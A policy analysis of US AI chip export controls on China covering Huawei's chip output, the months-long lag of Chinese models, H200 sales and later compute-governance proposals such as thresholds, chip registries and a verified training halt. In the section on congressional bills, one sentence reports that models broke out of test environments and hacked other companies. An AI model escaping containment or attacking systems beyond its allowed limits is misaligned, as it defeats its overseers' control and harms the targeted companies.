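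Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. At the top of the estimated range, it would be about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger is still large enough to train a powerful model. At 40% utilization:

81,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

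10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s) ≈ 36 days

A run the size of Grok 3 would take five or six months. Huawei's chips may not reach 40% utilization, but even at half that rate the site could finish such a run within a year. But a company with 14 times as much compute can run many more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese companies would need fewer foreign chips if Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, could replace them. Epoch AI compares its expected 2026 production with Nvidia's:

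| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Trillion operations per second at 4 bits | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and they are much slower, so they provide less than 4% as much total computing power. At 8 bits, Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is closer to Nvidia on memory speed, which matters most for running models. Per dollar, the two companies' leading chips are about equal in memory speed.

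The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will use foreign stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

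Chip speed is the longer-term problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of chips into one system. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in this area, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well these systems work.

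Forecasts to 2028 and beyond could easily be wrong, especially about a company with strong state support. But Huawei would have to beat the 2026 estimate by a factor of about 26 to match Nvidia. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Cambricon, also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

### The lag in models

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead before November 2026 at three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. These are rough estimates, and the nine-month figure is a prediction. Because Chinese developers usually publish their weights, the lag is also roughly the gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

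The lag is much shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. If leading developers quadrupled their training compute every year and compute alone determined quality, a developer with a fourteenth as much would be almost two years behind. Chinese developers do better than that because they can learn from published research, use compute efficiently and train on the outputs of American models.

In 2022, Sheehan expected the rule to largely deprive China of the compute it needed to train AI at scale. That has not happened. But a lag of a few months can still matter to a government that wants the best model first, and it matters more when models are improving faster.

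### What Chinese companies say about shortages

After the remote-access rule came out in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that its cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45%. Bankers also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

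These statements are fairly good evidence, since executives usually dislike telling investors about delays. They also help distinguish the controls' effect on training from their effect on inference. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said he saw no impact on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

Smaller companies are less able to absorb a shortage of computing power. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began limiting use of its chatbot on November 15, a day before BIS announced the new rule, and describes a slowdown in new models. The rule therefore can't have caused the shortage, though it will probably make it worse. Kok and her colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips and that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity.

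Chip prices also suggest that the controls constrained Chinese buyers. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, in an October procurement notice. That is over 60% more than Epoch AI's approximate price for the much faster B300.

Chinese chips have also been hard to use for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Things may have improved since, though the following claims come from companies with an interest in making them. Wu says Alibaba's own chips can now support training very large models, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter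 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

### Did the controls backfire?

Critics argue that Chinese companies found ways around the controls and that the American chip industry suffered most. Stockpiling is the clearest workaround. Before restrictions on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had accumulated more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026, so stockpiling seems to have delayed the effect of the memory controls by about two years.

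Shortages also encouraged Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes compute-efficient Chinese models gaining users, and Chinese chips starting to power both inference and training. Efficiency may not permanently narrow the gap, though, because American companies can use the better methods that Chinese laboratories publish, and run them on many more chips.

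Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to address with export controls. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the expensive experimentation, and the distiller gets some of the benefit over an ordinary internet connection. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies were clamping down on such tactics in November 2026, just as BIS restricted rented chips.

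The most serious charge is that Washington gave Huawei a protected market. By one estimate, Nvidia had about 95% of China's AI chip sales in 2022, and Hutong Research puts Nvidia's share in 2025 at 55%. Lau predicts that the controls will "speed up" the Chinese chip industry. Epoch AI says Huawei could benefit if Chinese laboratories have to use its chips, because they would find faults in its software and help fix them.

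But a protected market mainly helps a company that lacks customers, and Huawei is instead short of memory and factory capacity. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. This shortage supports Allen's 2022 reply to the same charge, in which he relied on the accompanying limits on Chinese chipmaking. The delay also means Huawei is not yet taking Nvidia's customers in other countries. The argument will weaken if Chinese suppliers learn to make good memory and lithography machines.

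So far, losing sales in China has not visibly damaged Nvidia's finances. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, were $2.4 billion, or about 2% of the total. Nvidia could sell more there without restrictions, since Tencent and Alibaba alone made almost $20 billion of capital investments in the same period. Jensen Huang argued in April that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, and the long-term risk he described is real.

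### Selling the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls, requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. But in July it promised to grant the licenses, a decision Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case the next month. The government now collected its share through a 25% tariff, by requiring Nvidia to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The administration may have chosen an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

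Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia AI chips (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000. If all ten had bought the maximum, they would have received 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will produce in 2026.

Beijing then became the main obstacle to H200 sales, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

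Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval by early November, in a story AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That would be more than seven times the capacity of Horinger. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters, it did not record them at all, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

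On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not give a reason. The American licensing policy was still in place, but neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government was making much use of it.

Selling the H200 can reasonably be defended on security grounds. By 2026 the chip was well behind Nvidia's best, and a government might be content to keep China a few years behind, which would be a return to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. But a 15% payment or a 25% tariff does not make a chip less useful for designing weapons. The terms suggest that the administration was weighing the security risk against money and trade concessions. A Chinese company could not tell from a chip's specifications whether it would be on sale the next year.

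That uncertainty gave China a reason to build its own chips even while Washington was offering to sell it American ones. An economist quoted by Kok and her colleagues concluded that China cannot depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders, and the same is true of American presidents. The reversals also weakened Washington's bargaining position, because a concession is worth little if the other government would rather not take it. Judging by the prices, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but they also needed Beijing's permission.

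### What the evidence supports

Nobody can compare China with a similar country that faced no controls. The controls themselves changed almost every year, and until November 2023 the A800 and H800 gave Chinese companies most of what the first rule was meant to deny them. China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, and by late 2026 Beijing was blocking imports that Washington had approved. American companies were also spending heavily on data centers for reasons unrelated to China. If Chinese models fall nine months behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the remote-access rule and how much to the crackdown on distillation that came with it.

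Even allowing for these doubts, the controls had a large effect on China's compute. If Chinese companies had bought 15% of Nvidia's 2026 production in the absence of controls, they would have received about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, four times Huawei's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that 3 million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Some of the effect came from the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment, without which Huawei could have filled much more of the gap.

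The controls probably delayed Chinese models as well, given what Tencent and others have said about training, but so far the delay looks like months rather than years. The evidence does not support claims that Chinese companies could no longer train advanced AI or that the controls have already made Huawei a match for Nvidia. It is still unknown whether the controls achieved their official purpose of keeping AI out of Chinese weapons.

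## What did later proposals for governing AI take from the chip controls?

The chip controls gave people who write about AI governance a real example of a government limiting compute. Proposed international schemes borrow from it openly, and several would count the same chips, rely on the same few suppliers and threaten to cut off sales in the same way. Laws on AI developers borrow much less. Their compute thresholds come from research papers and Executive Order 14110, and would probably be the same if BIS had never written ECCN 3A090.

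| Proposal | What it takes from the chip controls | Rule it draws on | Do its authors say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds in domestic law | Almost nothing | None | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | The worry that Chinese companies can rent what they can't buy | October 2022 | Yes |
| Chip registry | A definition of the chips to count | 3A090, as revised in October 2023 | Some do |
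| Chips in return for safety rules | The power of a few countries to withhold chips | October 2022 | Yes |
| Verified halt to large training runs | Export controls, as one tool among several | Chip controls in general | Partly |

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues described three things a government can do with compute:

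- Visibility is knowing who is building advanced AI and with what. The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 served this purpose.
- Allocation is changing who gets compute. Export controls do this by keeping chips from some buyers, and subsidies do it by helping others.
- Enforcement is preventing or punishing violations of a rule, for example by withholding chips from a company that breaks it.

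The paper uses the 2022 and 2023 chip rules mainly as proof that such policies are possible, and it explicitly avoids calling them wise or effective. When it discusses limiting how many chips a buyer can connect, it also quotes the question BIS asked in its October 2023 rule about keeping 3A090 chips out of large clusters.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss ideas that have nothing to do with export controls. One is a "compute reserve," in which governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. If AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. Its models are the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, OPEC and central banks. They disagree among themselves about which of their ideas would be desirable, and they warn that the reserve could give its members excessive power.

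The same few researchers wrote much of the later work. Haydn Belfield and Lennart Heim, two of the paper's lead authors, also wrote the treaty scheme and the cloud proposal described below. Agreement between these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

### Thresholds in European and state law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also place a model in this category because of its capabilities, and must keep the criteria up to date, as Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). EU negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed his order.

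California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations," the same number and phrase that appear in Biden's order. New York's RAISE Act also uses that number. Both states place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites *Frontier AI Regulation* and other research for the practice of tying scrutiny to training compute. He lists the order, the EU act and a draft Chinese AI law among the measures that adopted it. Chinese drafters had little reason to copy an American rule aimed at China, but they could use a general measure of training compute.

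The units also suggest that these laws did not come from 3A090. SB 53, like Biden's order, does not adjust for bit length as 3A090 does. The laws also treat developers the same whether they train on Nvidia's, Google's or Huawei's chips.

Caputo groups the thresholds with the chip controls because he thinks they all assume that AI improves mainly through ever larger training runs. That assumption was common among AI researchers by 2020, so lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento could have adopted it without taking it from the chip controls.

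### The bills before Congress

Three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses BIS, and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

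Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles an export license, and the AI Diffusion Rule had already required licenses to send some model weights abroad. But Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does with new models, and that practice explains the requirement more directly than export licensing does.

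The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to regulating compute itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, make companies accept limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." If the center counted compute as an input, it could cap the amount an American company used for training, which no chip rule has ever done. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

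The sponsors of the AI safety legislation outlined in 2026 did not present it as an extension of chip policy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions neither chips nor China. In it, Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

A fourth text, Anthropic's draft bill, does contain a compute threshold. It treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. The investor David Sacks objected that the threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is low enough to support his objection. By the method Clark used in 2024,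 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million on rented H100s, which a well-funded startup can afford. Despite the low threshold, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The state thresholds will probably survive even if Congress passes one of the three December bills, because none of them would override stronger state laws. By contrast, Trahan and Obernolte had proposed in June to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

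### Checking customers and counting chips

The idea that cloud providers should check their customers comes much more clearly from the October 2022 rule. A year later, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American providers verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute and report risky ones to the government. Their reasons were that Chinese companies could rent chips that the rule stopped them from buying, and that the government knew too little about who was building powerful AI in the United States.

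Biden's order included a version of this for foreign customers later the same month. Sastry and colleagues write that researchers had already proposed the provision to close a loophole in the 2022 controls. That proposal is better evidence of influence than any similarity in wording, because it connects a gap in the chip rule to a specific part of the order.

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold in total operations, like the one for training runs, because a provider can calculate a customer's total from its own bills. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer billed for 5 million H100-hours has used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, arguing that a provider can cut off a rental at any time, while the United States can't recall a chip after exporting it. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access was stricter.

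Rental checks reveal little about chips that a company owns. For those, Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry where chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip, and auditors would check for missing ones. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later smuggling cases suggest they would not be. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly disappeared after a Southeast Asian company had bought them, and none of the six would have known that they were missing.

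A registry must define which chips it covers, and later authors find 3A090 most useful for this. Aarne and Petrie call it a "proof of concept and starting point" for deciding which chips matter for AI, though they don't propose copying its exact thresholds. They argue that the October 2023 version covered the right chips, since buyers switched from legal workarounds to smuggling.

Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 until 2025, so an international registry that copied the export controls' definition of a restricted chip would have missed much of the compute China acquired in 2024.

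Aarne and Petrie's partial answer is to set the threshold for registration much lower than the threshold for any restriction. Listing a chip is a small burden, and governments could tighten the rules on listed chips later if they turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Like BIS, Aarne and Petrie would treat gaming cards more leniently, since few buyers could collect them in large numbers without attracting attention. They also expect a census of existing chips to be fairly easy, partly because export controls already require the large companies that own most of them to keep records. A registry could therefore take records from the chip controls as well as a definition.

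BIS asked for similar reports in its October 2024 program for approved foreign data centers, but only from companies that wanted American chips. An international registry would also have to cover governments that don't trust each other.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Export controls can also reward good behavior. According to Egan and Heim, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, argued in 2023 that the United States should sell its best chips only to buyers who agree to minimum safety standards. Belfield develops this idea into a system for countries, modeled on nuclear energy.

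Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries restrict exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for training frontier models and monitor whether countries followed them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support these standards by letting countries that met them import as many advanced chips as they liked and preventing others from building up large stocks.

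He writes that a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips began with the October 2022 controls, and presents his agreement as an extension of it. The supply chain makes the agreement practical, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the system between them. The purpose would change, because BIS asks whether a buyer is Chinese or might pass chips on to China, whereas access to chips under the agreement would depend on how well the buyer's country regulates AI.

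He would apply the same principle inside the United States. A developer that refused safety oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

Belfield accepted that many countries would resent the arrangement for dividing them into those allowed to have powerful AI and those not, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty as well. He expected trouble from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular, because they imported many chips and had no frontier AI regulation.

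Both countries have since accepted security conditions in return for chips, but apparently none that requires safety tests on AI models. The United States has also traded chips for investment and military help. Every such deal makes a later offer of chips in exchange for safety measures less valuable, because a buyer who already has the chips has no reason to accept new conditions until it needs the next generation.

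Some of the assumptions behind the scheme now look doubtful. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that smuggling was small and that the controls had enough bipartisan support to continue. Later estimates of smuggling are much higher, and Trump has approved sales of the H200 chip to China.

### A verified halt

The most ambitious proposals would stop everyone from training models above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a system for tracking chips and customers, and legal controls on exports and chip production. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI co-wrote the paper. Most of the proposed mechanisms come from a 2024 study by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced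 AI.

This system includes export controls, but its example thresholds come from other sources. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU act and Biden's order as the basis for using the number of operations to trigger a halt, and mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling.

That ceiling would be very strict. It is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It would also be hard to check by counting chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, and at 40% utilization:

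1.16 × 10⁶ × 989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) ≈ 6 hours

An inspector who knew where all the chips were would still need to know what they had been used for. The alternative is to ban large clusters. About 800 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year at the same utilization, so a limit on cluster size would have to be at least that low. That is close to the limit of about 760 H100s in the November 2026 rule on remote access, though this may be a coincidence.

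A halt would also have to bind the United States, which the chip controls have never done. The US government can already block chip sales to other countries under existing law. To limit training at home, the government would need something like the SAFE AI Act's power over development inputs, and other governments would want proof that it was using that power.

Time may be the greatest difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI companies could pass dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028. The nuclear system, one of their models, developed slowly. Belfield notes that IAEA members took 13 years after the agency's founding to agree on standard inspection terms.

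### Rivalry and trust

The main objection to all the international schemes is that they rest on chip controls meant to keep the United States ahead of China. A government targeted by Sullivan's policy of keeping the largest possible lead has good reason to race, to build its own chips and to suspect that any American safety proposal is another attempt to hold it back.

Chinese officials have made this argument from the start. On October 8, 2022, the day after BIS released the first rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. China published its Global AI Governance Initiative a year later, one day after the second set of chip rules. The initiative supports testing AI for risks and keeping it under human control, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through unilateral coercion. When American and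 Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions.

These statements serve China's interests, and its government might have resisted inspections anyway. Still, the Geneva meeting directly supports the objection, because the chip controls took up time at a meeting about safety. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that denying chips can worsen tensions and encourage other countries to make their own, and they note that China responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

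Supporters of compute governance reply that chips are among the few parts of AI development that rivals can count. In the late 1950s, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure for a larger American arsenal. Sastry and colleagues argue that hidden AI projects could create similar pressure, and that verified information about compute would calm such fears, though it might sometimes intensify competition instead. Belfield adds that his agreement would at least let China get the restrictions relaxed if it could prove that its safeguards worked.

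The Cold War also shows that denying a rival technology can coexist with arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles in 1972 and checked compliance by satellite, while CoCom was restricting sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc. Chip controls therefore don't necessarily rule out an agreement.

But the comparison has a weakness. The United States is withholding from China the same chips that both countries would have to declare, whereas it did not try to stop Moscow from buying the missiles it wanted to count. Chinese companies that declared smuggled chips would be admitting that they had broken American law, but a registry without those chips would miss several hundred thousand. An agreement would probably need an amnesty, which none of these proposals discusses in detail.

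The offer of chips has also lost some of its appeal, since Beijing now wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. An agreement that didn't cover those chips would leave out a growing part of China's compute. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering chip factories and some of their machinery as well as chips, a step that requires China's consent.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. It would be easier to create and could still keep allies from undercutting each other on safety, but it would not cover China, whose models are only months behind American ones. Rivals could check an agreement by counting chips, but China would still need a reason to sign one, and the controls have made it harder to find one.

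### Cheaper training, reasoning models and scattered clusters

Every compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as training becomes more efficient. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) puts the improvement from better algorithms at around 400% a year, or a factor of five. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

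Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances also help the companies with the most compute, which will stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. Regulators would then only have to follow the frontier. This is reasonable for risks that depend on who is ahead, but less reassuring for biological weapons, because a model that can help make one remains dangerous after better models exist unless defenses have also improved.

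Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the compute threshold whenever a new model uses less compute to match an older one. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, and Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered too many.

Reasoning models cause a different problem for compute thresholds. Developers give these models much more training after the first large run, and the models use more compute to work through each question. Ball writes that many thresholds failed to cover reasoning models even though these models were plainly at the frontier. Caputo thinks regulators could include them under the EU act only by stretching its phrase about "cumulative" training compute.

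Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid reports that larger initial training runs had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out the following month, so scaling had not ended. But GPT-5, whose training run was probably smaller, later supported his point about the thresholds.

SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later training and modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, and neither do the other training thresholds. Hardware rules have an advantage here because a chip has the same total processing performance whether it trains a model or runs one. In 2026, BIS extended its controls to running models without inventing a new unit, though the existing unit still leaves out memory.

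Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The rules would cover everything a frontier developer does, including its internal research, and would not need rewriting each time training methods changed. State laws with revenue tests and the original FRONTIER Act, which used developer size, already partly take this approach. Regulating companies works less well between countries, because American officials can't inspect a Chinese company's research practices but might be able to agree with China on a number of chips.

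Chip-based rules are harder to apply to spread-out clusters, and developers are learning to train models across several data centers. Belfield admits that progress in distributed training would weaken the case for all his proposals. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model on large numbers of home computers, but are much less certain about training across data centers. A registry would still list the chips wherever they were, but regulators would have to work out which sites were working together, as BIS now does when it adds up the compute of "linked data centers." Two sites can connect for a training run and disconnect before anyone inspects them.
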